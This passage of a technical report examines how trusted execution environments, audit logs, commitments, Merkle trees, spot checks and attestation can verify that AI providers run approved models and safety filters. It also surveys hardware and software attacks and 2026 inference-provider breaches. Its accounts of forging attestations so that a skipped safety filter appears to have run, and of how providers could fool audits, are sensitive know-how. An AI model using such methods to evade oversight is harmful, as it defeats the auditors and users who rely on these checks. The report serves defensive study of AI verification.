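- The model is trustworthy and good enough at the task.

A TEE can help a lot with the first two, but it can't make a model competent. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model that newer ones have long since surpassed, to check solutions to a coloring puzzle. It was right only 35% of the time, but it wrote correct code for the check more often. Where an ordinary program can do the job, it makes sense to have the model write the program and let both sides review it. For less precise questions, the parties have to rely on tests of the model rather than the kind of proof cryptography can offer.

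Duddu and He (2026) built the first working version in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. In one experiment, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions about private documents inside a TEE. When the questions were hostile, the unprotected models repeated sensitive details word for word in 57 to 100% of cases, so the details leaked through the answers even though the TEE worked as intended.

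To reduce leaks, they trained the models to resist such questions and had a second model check every answer and rewrite any that revealed too much. Word-for-word leaks under hostile questioning fell to about 1%. With paraphrases and hints included, the measured rate was at most 3%, or 5% for questions that asked for the secret indirectly. The true rates could be higher, because an automatic tool decided which details were sensitive and the tests ignored anything it missed.

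The models answered in 2 to 3 seconds, but the check added 8.6 seconds and a rewrite added another 29.4. Attestation added at most 0.13% to the computing time. A monitor that can only answer yes or no never needs a rewrite, so a plan should allow free text only for questions that require it.

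## Audit logs that show compliance without storing content

An auditor who visits an AI company in December may want to know whether its safety filter was running in June. A fresh attestation covers only the software running in December, so the auditor needs records from June. Ordinary server logs are weak evidence because, as *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) points out, the organization that produces them also controls the system that could alter them.

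In Gloria Z's plan, the company declares every piece of work its machines do. Each declaration lists the server, the model, the time, and hashes in place of the data used and the output produced. The auditor has to confirm that the declarations are accurate and complete, and that the work followed the rules. The auditor can't confirm completeness from the log alone, because work the company never logged doesn't appear in it.

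### A log entry without the prompt

The program that handles the request can write the log entry inside the TEE, where the operator can't change it. An entry might contain these fields:

| Field | What it helps the auditor establish |
|---|---|
| Serial number | That nobody has removed an entry |
| Time | Which rules applied |
| Hash of the model's weights | Which model ran |
| Measurement of the program | That every answer had to pass through the filter |
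| Hash of the filter and its policy | Which version of the filter ran |
| Outcome | Whether the filter allowed or blocked the request |
| Number of tokens | Roughly how much computing the request used |
| Commitment to the prompt and answer | That nobody has swapped the text since |

The token count is enough to roughly estimate the number of operations because a model does about two per token for each parameter it uses. A model that uses 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 trillion operations to process 1,000 tokens.

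### Why a bare hash is not enough

Using a hash of the prompt for the last field can reveal the prompt. Nobody can work backward from a hash to the text, but anyone can guess the text and check the guess. If a user asks "Am I pregnant?", an attacker who can compute a billion hashes per second can hash a list of a billion common questions in one second and look for a match.

*Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique* (2019), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and the Spanish data protection authority, warns that hashing personal data can leave a high risk of identification. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority and EDPS Release Guidance on Hashing for Data Pseudonymization*, the risk grows if the attacker knows what kind of data was hashed, such as Spanish phone numbers. These have nine digits, so there are at most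 a billion to try.

A commitment solves this by adding a secret random value. The program picks a random 256-bit number r and computes

C = H(r || m),

where m is the text. It logs C and keeps r secret. An attacker who guesses the right text still can't confirm it without r, which has 2^256 possible values. The provider can't cheat either, because it can't feasibly find a different text and random value that give the same C. To open the commitment, someone reveals r and m, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

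The program could send r to the user along with the answer. The user could then prove to an auditor exactly what they asked and what the model answered, even after the provider has deleted its copy.

Other fields with few possible values need the same protection. The outcome has only two, so a bare hash of it would hide nothing. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a working prototype of a log that stores a hash of each request instead of the prompt. It computes this hash from the request alone, and Beshane acknowledges that such hashes don't keep easily guessed fields confidential.

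### One hash for a billion entries

Publishing every entry would expose times and sizes. A Merkle tree lets the provider instead publish a single hash that commits it to the content of the whole log. The provider hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains.

We can illustrate this with the toy hash from the measured boot example, which joins two two-digit numbers and takes the remainder after division by 97. Suppose four entries A, B, C and D have the hashes 12, 45, 31 and 88.

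- A and B give 1245, which leaves 81.
- C and D give 3188, which leaves 84.
- These two results give 8184, which leaves 36, the root.

To prove that C is in the log, the provider hands over C's entry and the numbers 88 and 81. The auditor hashes the entry to get 31, combines it with 88 to get 84, combines 81 with 84 to get 36, and compares this with the published root. The auditor doesn't have to see the other three entries. If the provider had altered C so that its hash was 32, the root would have been 39.

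Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to this inclusion proof. In a log with room for 2^30 entries (about 1.07 billion), a proof needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. Duddu and He use the same tree structure to make one hardware signature cover results for many parties, because signing is the slow step.

In Beshane's tests on an Apple M4 Pro chip, building and signing a tree of 100,000 entries took 97 milliseconds, and checking one inclusion proof took 4 microseconds. If the service answers the user before the entry is on disk, a crash can erase the evidence. Waiting for the disk on every request cut the prototype's throughput from about 27,000 requests per second to about 240. At that rate, the hypothetical service with 100 million requests a day, or about 1,160 per second on average, would need at least five such logs running in parallel. The wait added about 16 milliseconds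 per request, which chatbot users would not notice.

A provider with the signing key could still show different versions of the log to different auditors. Beshane's prototype doesn't prevent this. Publishing every root in a transparency log would prevent it, because all auditors would then check against the same root.

### Spot checks

A Merkle tree proves that an entry hasn't changed, but the entry may have been false from the start. A provider could log its approved model while running a cheaper one on machines without TEEs. To detect this, the auditor can pick entries at random and have a TEE repeat the work:

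1. The provider publishes the root.
2. The auditor picks entries at random.
3. The provider proves that each one is in the tree and sends the TEE the encrypted prompt, answer and random value.
4. The TEE checks the commitment, runs the model and the filter again, and reports only whether the results agree.

The auditor must wait until the root is public before choosing which entries to check, since a provider that knew the choice in advance could record only those entries honestly. For this reason, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which applies spot checks to both training and inference, hides the random choice until the audit.

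If 1% of entries are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. The formula is the same as the one for an attacker's repeated attempts.

| Share of false entries | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of samples needed hardly depends on the size of the log, so 300 work as well for a billion entries as for a million. But spot checks are very unlikely to catch rare exceptions. If a provider let one favored customer skip the filter ten times in a billion requests, 300 samples would have about a 0.0003% chance of including any of those ten.

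Spot checks also conflict with deleting prompts, because the TEE can't repeat the work without the text. The provider could keep encrypted prompts for an hour, let the auditor draw a sample, and delete the rest. *IMMACULATE* (2026) avoids using users' prompts. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, asks questions, then reveals who they are and demands proof that the provider ran the right model. The provider records about one kilobyte of intermediate data per token so that it can supply this proof. This protects privacy better than sampling users' prompts, but it works only if the provider can't recognize the auditor's accounts.

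### Answers that do not reproduce exactly

A model may answer the same prompt differently on a second run, even if the software always picks the most likely token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a Qwen model gave 80 different answers.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It calculates (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, because it rounds 1004 down both times, but 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010. On a GPU, the order of additions often depends on how many other requests it is handling. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

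Karvonen and colleagues therefore have the auditor feed the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the model instead of generating a new answer. The auditor checks, at each position, which token the copy would have picked after the same preceding text. Processing existing text is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so the provider and the auditor must also share a seed, the number from which software generates its random values. The software then gives each token a total of

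z = score + T × g,

where g is the token's random value and T sets how much randomness matters. It picks the token with the highest z. The auditor subtracts the z of the provider's token from the highest z. The difference is zero if they agree, usually small after a rounding error, and often large if the provider ran a different model.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the tests. The auditor averages the differences over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds what honest machines produce. With 300 tokens, this method almost perfectly distinguished a model from a version of it compressed to four bits per parameter. Small changes were harder to detect when the honest machines used different types of GPU. The log entry should also commit to the seed. Otherwise, the provider could try many seeds after the fact and declare the one that fits best.

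Other researchers make the answers reproducible. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens quickly, recalculates them in a fixed order before releasing them, and goes back if the results differ. *MarginGate* (2026) recalculates only the steps where the top two tokens are close, which was 19% of steps for an 8-billion-parameter model and 15% for a 14-billion-parameter one. It works only if the software always picks the top token. With reproducible answers, an auditor could compare hashes. A zero-knowledge proof would spare the auditor from recomputing anything, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes per token.

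### What times, sizes and account numbers reveal

A log that stores no text can still reveal a person's habits. If it lists an account number and a time for every request, it shows when the person sleeps, when they work and perhaps whether they observe the Sabbath.

Sizes can be just as revealing. An employer that knows a leaked memo is 4,812 tokens long could search the log for a request of about that size and find out who asked a chatbot to summarize the memo. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) warns that even the length of a log entry may reveal the type or sensitivity of the event. Gloria Z adds that someone who knows when certain requests were made could match them with the traffic on a machine and identify users. Detailed counters of a chip's activity would help an auditor measure computing use, but researchers have used such counters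 to extract secrets from TEEs.

To account for computing power, the auditor needs only the total for each hour, not the size of each request. The program in the TEE can publish the total and put only a commitment to the token count in each entry. It can also round times to the hour, make all entries the same length and replace account numbers with the daily tags described earlier. The provider would then publish only the roots and the totals, and the auditor would see only the sampled entries. However, hourly figures are harder to compare with other evidence, such as a sudden rise in a data center's power use. A very small service would also need longer periods, since an hourly total reveals a lot if only one person was online.

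### Testing a model that nobody hands over

A model's hash is useful to an auditor only if someone has tested the model it identifies. Developers don't want to share their weights with testers, who don't want to share their questions because a developer could train the model to pass the test.

In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the developer and the auditor each check a TEE's attestation, then the developer sends it the encrypted model weights and the auditor sends it the encrypted test program and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and releases a single overall result. It also signs a statement that links this result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.

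The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Schnabl and colleagues list prices per 100,000 tokens of $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on the GPU. At those prices, the TEE costs 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the GPU. They report the latter figure as 21.7, which is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU.

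Most of that overhead comes from the lack of a GPU. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system built with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. Its attestation covers hashes of the question, model, answer and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), along with the GPU's report. The table compares running times for Llama-3.1-8B inside the TEE with and without these proofs.

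| Task | Without proofs | With proofs |
|---|---|---|
| A standard knowledge test, with the questions in protected memory | 7.7 minutes | 7.9 minutes |
| The same test, reading questions from an untrusted disk | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| One question | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |
| A session of 50 questions | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |

The single question takes three times as long because hashing the model takes about 27 seconds. A real service could hash the model once when it loads, so the figures for a session are more relevant.

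OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried the idea across organizations with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. In Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues' *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the small model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. A researcher wrote the test using fake data, both sides reviewed and approved the code, and a protected H100 machine ran it. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. They spent 1 minute and 11 seconds of that waiting for the computers and the rest agreeing on what to run.

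Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that this approach "could be applied at scale today". That seems premature after a test with five rows of data, and Trask and colleagues list larger GPU clusters as future work. The pilot does show that two organizations can agree on a test without seeing each other's data. Harack is more cautious about state secrets, and would want checks between rival governments to run in a neutral data center under joint supervision.

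### Checking that the tested model is the one answering

A developer could have a careful model tested and then serve a different one. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the TEE that serves users first downloads the signed test statement and includes it in its own attestation. When the developer loads a model, the TEE hashes it and stops if the hash differs from the one in the statement. With each answer, the user gets a signed record that covers the model, the test result, the prompt and the answer. If the answer is harmful, the user can show a regulator that a model with a good score produced it.

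Gloria Z warns that a careless hashing scheme, such as one that ignores the order of the weights, could give two very different models the same hash. The hash also has to cover the system prompt, which can make a tested model behave in untested ways. Microsoft's confidential AI service has a public policy that names the approved model, software and system prompt versions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

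Compression is another weak point. Schnabl and colleagues allow a developer to test a compressed model and serve the full one, with an attestation that the first came from the second. But the two can behave differently. In their tests, the compressed model answered 51.4% of knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full one. It would be better to run safety tests on the exact model that users get.

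### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to log events automatically, so that people can trace how the systems work and spot risks. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions or law enforcement. An ordinary chatbot is not covered unless someone adapts it to such a purpose.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text of the Act. Providers and the organizations that use their systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers must also give authorities access to these logs on a reasoned request.

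These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the start date is August 2, 2028, according to *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The data minimization rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, allows organizations to keep only the personal data they need. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) applies this rule to AI logs. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that in 2022 Belgium's data protection authority reprimanded an organization for logging too much about people's requests to have their data deleted.

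Logs without content clearly fail Article 12 for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, because these systems must log the input data that led to a match. For other systems, the article doesn't mention prompts or answers, so whether such logs comply depends largely on how regulators interpret "traceability".

Researchers tend to read Article 12 of the EU AI Act as requiring more than the log described here. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a tool for finding compliance gaps, calls for each entry to contain a reference to the input and the output itself. A commitment could serve as the reference, but the entry would still lack the output. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even inputs and outputs aren't enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal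 Findings* (2026) accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12, but questions whether it can support the human oversight that Article 14 requires.

The last objection is the most convincing. If a hiring system rejects someone, a log without content can prove that the approved model and filter processed the application, but not that the rejection was fair. To check fairness, somebody has to keep the application and the system's answer, and the employer is the obvious choice because it already has the application. The AI provider's log could still omit both.

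Removing the content doesn't take a log outside the GDPR. In guidelines on blockchains, which are also permanent records, EU data protection authorities treat even a hash with a secret random value as personal data, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*. A provider should therefore publish only the roots and totals, and delete the entries and random values once the retention period ends. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) instead encrypts its records and destroys the keys, but leaves open whether this counts as erasure under the GDPR, which depends partly on whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person. A Merkle root has the advantage that nobody can trace its 32 bytes to anyone once every copy of the entries is gone.

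## How the hardware and the software around it fail

The filters, signed monitoring plans and log entries described so far all depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) that keeps the operator out and correctly reports which code it runs. An attacker who can read the TEE's memory can read the chats on that machine, and one who can forge an attestation can claim that a safety filter ran when it didn't. Forgery usually exposes chats as well, because a user's app will encrypt its prompts for any machine whose attestation passes the app's checks.

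In 2025, academic researchers did both with equipment that cost less than a good laptop. The intruders who attacked AI services in November 2026 didn't need to, because they found badly configured servers and flawed software.

### Tapping the memory

Current server processors encrypt the data they send to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at some address, anyone watching the wires to memory sees only two ciphertexts there and may work out which is which without the encryption key. Similar patterns can reveal a secret key.

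Intel's original SGX avoided this by mixing a changing counter into each encryption, which also exposed attempts to put back old data. But the counters used time and memory, and the protected area could hold a few hundred megabytes at most. Intel dropped the counters when it extended SGX to large servers, and AMD's SEV never had them.

Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 exploited this design. DDR4 and DDR5 are the previous and current generations of server memory.

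| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Protection broken | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | The chip's attestation key, and so forged reports |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Readable memory on Intel; on AMD, altered software behind a valid report |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, and secret keys from programs on AMD machines |

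TEE.fail, by researchers mainly at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, matters most for AI services, because many run on TDX or SEV-SNP. The paper also showed that an attacker could present a forged Intel report together with a genuine one from an NVIDIA chip elsewhere. The user would then believe that a protected GPU was handling the prompt.

All three attacks require the attacker to open the server, fit a device between the processor and its memory, and control the server's main software, so none of them works over the internet. However, an attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign false reports about machines anywhere until the manufacturer revokes the key, and may therefore need to break only one chip in a laboratory.

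Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise these products will stop physical attacks on memory, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. That position is reasonable if the customer is mainly worried about hackers and a large cloud company guards the building, but it doesn't help an auditor who suspects the building's owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that calls for TEEs with protection against physical attacks for models at RAND's two highest security levels. By the manufacturers' own account, today's server processors don't provide that protection by themselves.

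Phala, which runs AI models in TEEs, responded with a scheme called Proof of Cloud, in which outside witnesses confirm that a particular chip is in a known data center. Phala wants to use it to detect and revoke moved or compromised hardware, and it told users they didn't need to do anything. That message was too reassuring, because a record of a chip's location makes it harder to use a key stolen from a chip outside a known data center but doesn't show what the data center's own staff have attached to the memory.

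*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that a cloud company could vouch for its own machines, but that Google's attestation contained no real endorsement of its machines. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild Google's firmware to check it, because Google compiles it with in-house tools.

A lasting fix would need new chips that detect old data and vary the encryption with every write, which would make them somewhat slower. Until then, the only protection is to use locks, cameras and tamper-evident seals to keep people away from the machines.

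### Side channels and old firmware

A side channel leaks information through how a computer works, such as how long a computation takes, rather than through its output. Processors save time by fetching data before they need it and reordering instructions, and Gloria Z notes that this makes their behavior hard to reason about. In 2018 an attack called Foreshadow exploited such shortcuts to steal SGX attestation keys using software alone. Intel had to change the firmware and issue new keys.

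Researchers keep finding flaws of this sort. In January 2026, researchers at the German institute CISPA published StackWarp, an attack that let a malicious host interfere with programs inside AMD's confidential virtual machines. AMD released firmware updates. Attacks like these require full control of the host's software but no special equipment. The operator already has that control, and an intruder with an administrator's password may get it.

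Firmware updates protect users only if someone installs them and the user's app requires them. An attestation includes the firmware version so that the app can check it. If the app doesn't, an operator can keep running old firmware with a published vulnerability and still pass attestation.

Other side channels come from how AI services work, and a perfect chip wouldn't close them. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, review attacks that infer other customers' prompts from timing and read encrypted answers from the lengths of network packets. The timing attacks work because services save intermediate results for the beginnings of prompts, so an answer starts sooner if its prompt begins like one that another customer sent recently. The packet attacks work because a chatbot sends its answer a few letters at a time, and encryption doesn't hide the length of each piece.

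An ordinary customer can measure timing, and anyone on the network path can record packet lengths. The fixes are to keep a separate cache for each customer and to pad every packet to the same size. Both add some expense or delay, but a service advertised as private should probably use them.

### The manufacturer's power to certify keys

An app trusts an attestation because the manufacturer has certified the key that signed it. But nothing forces a manufacturer to certify only keys that are locked inside real chips. It could certify a key on an engineer's laptop, and whoever held that key could sign a report for any software. The certificate chain would be valid, so the user's app would accept the report. The key holder could forge audit results and pose as a TEE to collect prompts.

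This attack requires the manufacturer's cooperation, which a government might obtain by law, pressure or infiltration, but it doesn't require a laboratory. No public evidence shows that Intel, AMD or NVIDIA has taken part in such an attack, though an outsider would have great difficulty finding that evidence. No software update could prevent the attack.

A public log of every certified key would help a little, because a manufacturer that certified a false key would have to list it, although the entry would look like a genuine one. A service could also publish a list of the chips it owns and have the app reject all others, so a false key would have to appear on that list too.

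### What WhatsApp's measurements missed

A TEE's report can also be accurate but leave out something important. Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to audit WhatsApp's private AI system before launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues after twelve weeks of work: 8 high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational.

A third-party summary with the title *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains four of them:

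- The virtual machine loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious operator could have used them to make the approved program load extra code.
- The hypervisor gives each virtual machine a description of the devices attached to it. The measurement didn't cover this description, so a false one could have introduced a fake device with access to protected memory.
- The check for outdated firmware relied on a version number supplied by the firmware itself, not the one in AMD's signed certificate.
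- The user's app didn't send a fresh random number with its request for an attestation. Someone who once stole a server's connection keys could have reused them with the old report indefinitely.

In the first two cases, every hash would have matched. The earlier toy boot process would fail in the same way if it skipped the settings file, because the register would show 47 whether chat logging was on or off. In either case, an attacker who controlled the host could have read messages without buying any equipment.

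Trail of Bits also warned that the attestation wasn't tied to Meta's own machines, so a compromised chip elsewhere could have been used to impersonate a WhatsApp server. It found that Meta could have identified users by changing the keys it gave their apps. It also found that outsiders had trouble confirming what was in the virtual machine's image because they couldn't reproduce it from its source.

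In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits says that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model. CyberInsider (2026) reports more broadly that Meta addressed every issue before release. The narrower statement is safer because it comes from the auditors. Some repairs are visible from outside. For example, the audit found that entries in the transparency log never expired, and Meta has since added the expiry dates described earlier.

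The auditors conclude that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability". The remedy is to measure or reject every input, but that requires identifying them all first. Trail of Bits has found a comparable problem in other confidential computing systems, whose disk encryption let anyone with access to the disks extract and change data.

### Two million planted secrets

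The attacks above don't show how often people steal prompts in practice. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, tried to find out by sending AI services about two million prompts containing planted secrets, or "canary tokens".

In *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, Constantin (2026) describes a test in which researchers put a unique web link and working passwords for empty Amazon cloud accounts in each prompt. If a person or program opened the link or tried a password, the researchers knew which prompt they had read. The researchers ran the test from July to November 2026 and found intruders stealing data from three companies that host AI models. The oldest break-in dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew about the break-ins until Dragos told them.

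In the largest case, the intruders took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 cloud passwords. They tested some of the passwords within hours. Real customers were using the same services, so the intruders almost certainly copied their prompts too.

Three is a minimum, because the method detects only thieves who use what they steal. A thief who tried one in every 1,000 stolen passwords would have had about an 82% chance (0.999^200) of taking 200 of them unnoticed. A thief who only read business plans would not have been detected.

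The zero data retention (ZDR) flag on some of the stolen requests didn't protect them, because an intruder inside the system can copy a prompt while the model is processing it.

Other leaks involved no break-in. On one marketplace, requests go to the cheapest reseller, and the resellers could read and keep them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) also reports that systems at an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts the lab received, and in about two thirds of those marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection".

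The Chinese company MiniMax then explained that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them and automatically visited some of them, including links from ZDR requests. MiniMax has switched this off for the affected traffic and deleted the links. It says it found no other sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or answers had reached outsiders. Nobody had limited the safety monitor's outputs, even though a private link can be as sensitive as a password.

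On November 22, the router OpenRouter announced that it had removed three hosting companies and withdrawn zero data retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints, each offering one company's version of a model. Dragos had flagged some of the 125, and OpenRouter included the others as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems and had not named the three companies by December 1. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, says they appear to be AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala.

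### Phala, NEAR AI and Venice

Phala's presence on that list is surprising, because it sells only inference in TEEs. OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day and has sent none since November 11. (The figure of 648,000 tokens a day quoted earlier must therefore come from after the cutoff or cover a small part of this traffic.)

According to Miller's account of Phala's incident report, the server that leaked was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. The intruders also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft. Software developer Steve Phillips had already reported that Phala's live traffic was passing through software left in a bypass mode.

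On May 31, in Phala's second serious incident of the year, an attacker found that the company's control software did not properly check who was allowed to change a customer's virtual machine. Phala (2026) reports that the attacker replaced the script that runs before launch with one that copied out the customer's secrets, and that about 17 hours passed between the first confirmed intrusion and the repair.

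This affected only machines that got their decryption keys from Phala's ordinary key service. Customers of its other key service, which works with a public blockchain, were safe, probably because a changed script would have needed new approval there. The chip worked as designed in both cases, but the ordinary key service evidently kept releasing secrets to a machine that somebody had altered.

NEAR AI also runs models in TEEs. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source inference engine on its servers, and gained control of the software on one of them. On November 8, the intruder could have read requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The hardware that kept the operator out of the TEE did not protect these requests from the intruder, whose code was running inside it.

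From that server, the intruder reached other systems and downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users, along with chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that had never been in a TEE. NEAR AI has repaired SGLang on all its servers, replaced its passwords and keys, and told the affected users.

Miller adds that one of SGLang's control functions could run new code and should have required a password, but NEAR AI had never set one. Only the company's proxy restricted access to the function, and the proxy had a bug. An attestation of this server would have looked normal throughout, because the server was running exactly the software NEAR AI had published. Anyone could have seen from the public settings that the password was missing.

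The third case is a design weakness in Venice, a service that resells private inference. When a user sends Venice an encrypted prompt, the request also contains the key for encrypting the answer. That key is outside the encrypted part, and Venice's server rewrites it on every request. On November 25 a researcher known as KTibow pointed out that an insider or intruder could substitute their own key and read the answers, and potentially the rest of the conversation. The TEE would work correctly but encrypt each answer with the attacker's key. The fix is to put the user's key inside the encrypted part, where nobody can change it in transit.

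Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* identifies another weakness on the same route. The gateway that decrypts Venice's prompts runs a development version of its system software and assembles its own program at startup, so the hardware doesn't measure one fixed program that reviewers could examine in advance.

| Case | State of the TEE | What went wrong | What was at risk |
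|---|---|---|---|
| Phala, May and June | In use | Control software outside it | Customers' stored secrets |
| Phala, November | In bypass mode | Configuration and dashboard | Prompts |
| NEAR AI's model server | In use | Flawed code inside it | Requests during processing |
| NEAR AI's 18 agents | Not in use | Intruder came from another server | Chat history, settings and logs |
| Venice | In use | Unprotected key outside it | Answers (a reported weakness, not an observed theft) |

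Nobody broke the chip in any of these cases. That is mildly good news for the hardware, but it is little evidence of how the chips would hold up against a determined owner, because the intruders had easier ways in. It is also no reason to think that private inference is safer than ordinary hosting in practice. Phala was apparently one of only three companies that OpenRouter removed, although Miller estimates that all TEE providers combined handle no more than 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic.

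### Audits and bug bounties

Many TEE services share software, so one flaw can affect several companies. NEAR AI, Phala and Venice all depend on an open-source framework called dstack. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, by zkSecurity in 2025. By comparison, Meta paid for a twelve-week review by Trail of Bits and a separate review of 115 person-days by NCC Group (2025).

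Volunteers have filled part of the gap. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every software image NEAR AI has released since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions needed no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. But it missed the function that could run code and the bug in the proxy. Volunteers, including Miller, have also reviewed Venice's code four times since March, but none noticed the weakness that KTibow found.

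Professional auditors might have done better, but NEAR AI has released dozens of images since July, and auditors who spent twelve weeks on each would never catch up. It makes more sense to audit the whole system once, keep the parts that handle readable text small and stable, and then review each change to them.

Automatic checks can cover some of the rest. A public registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, verifies several providers' attestations every day. It would have a fair chance of detecting a server in bypass mode if that server's attestation were among those it checks. The daily check can't assess hidden backdoors or how upgrades are handled, so the registry's maintainers assess those separately.

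Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, would be a cheap addition. Miller knows of no private inference provider whose bounty program covers this software. Apple, by contrast, has offered up to $1 million for the most serious attacks on Private Cloud Compute. KTibow's discovery suggests capable people are already looking for flaws, and a bounty would encourage more of them to look.

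Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defenses and found that a customer can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without the provider's cooperation. Planted secrets are a partial exception. Any business can put a fake password in its prompts without the provider's help and watch for someone to use it, but this reveals a leak only after it has happened. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to test its hosting companies continuously.

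### Proving that the serving code is correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification for every possible input. A proof covers all the ways a program could go wrong that the specification describes, whereas an audit only samples them. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. It has nearly 9,000 lines of code, and the original proof took about 20 person-years.

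An inference engine and its GPU drivers are large and change constantly, so they would be a poor first target for formal verification, even though proof tools have improved a lot. A small gateway would be a better one. The trusted part of the AEGIS router, for example, has only 851 lines. A proof could aim to show that such a program sends answers only to the user who asked and sends nothing else out except the agreed safety signal.

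A gateway like that would limit the damage from flaws in the code behind it. If NEAR AI's intruder had taken over an inference engine that could communicate only through a verified gateway, they would have had trouble copying out other users' chats. They might still have hidden stolen text in answers to their own questions, so the engine would also have to handle each user's request in isolation.

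A proof covers only what the specification states. People would have specified that the measurement must include the hypervisor's description of devices only if they had already thought of an attack that uses this description. Formal verification also assumes that the processor executes instructions correctly and leaks nothing through side channels.

### Open chip designs

Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem with using TEEs in AI governance. Outsiders can check a program by reading its source code and comparing its hash, but they can't check a processor from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA this way.

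Two projects open part of the hardware to inspection. OpenTitan, which Google helped start, is a complete open design for a small security chip. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is an open design for a block that manufacturers can build into larger processors. Both hold the chip's identity and measure the first firmware, which are the first steps of attestation. Reviewers can check the designs for mistakes and deliberate backdoors in those steps.

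That is a real improvement, but it leaves out the processor cores, the caches and the memory encryption, which are the parts Foreshadow and TEE.fail attacked. A finished chip also has no hash to compare with the published design. To confirm that a factory built that design, inspectors would have to image the chip's layers, which generally destroys the chip. They could image and discard a sample of chips, but they would almost certainly miss a single altered chip among thousands. Open designs also don't stop a manufacturer from certifying a key that isn't in any chip.

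### Keys from several manufacturers

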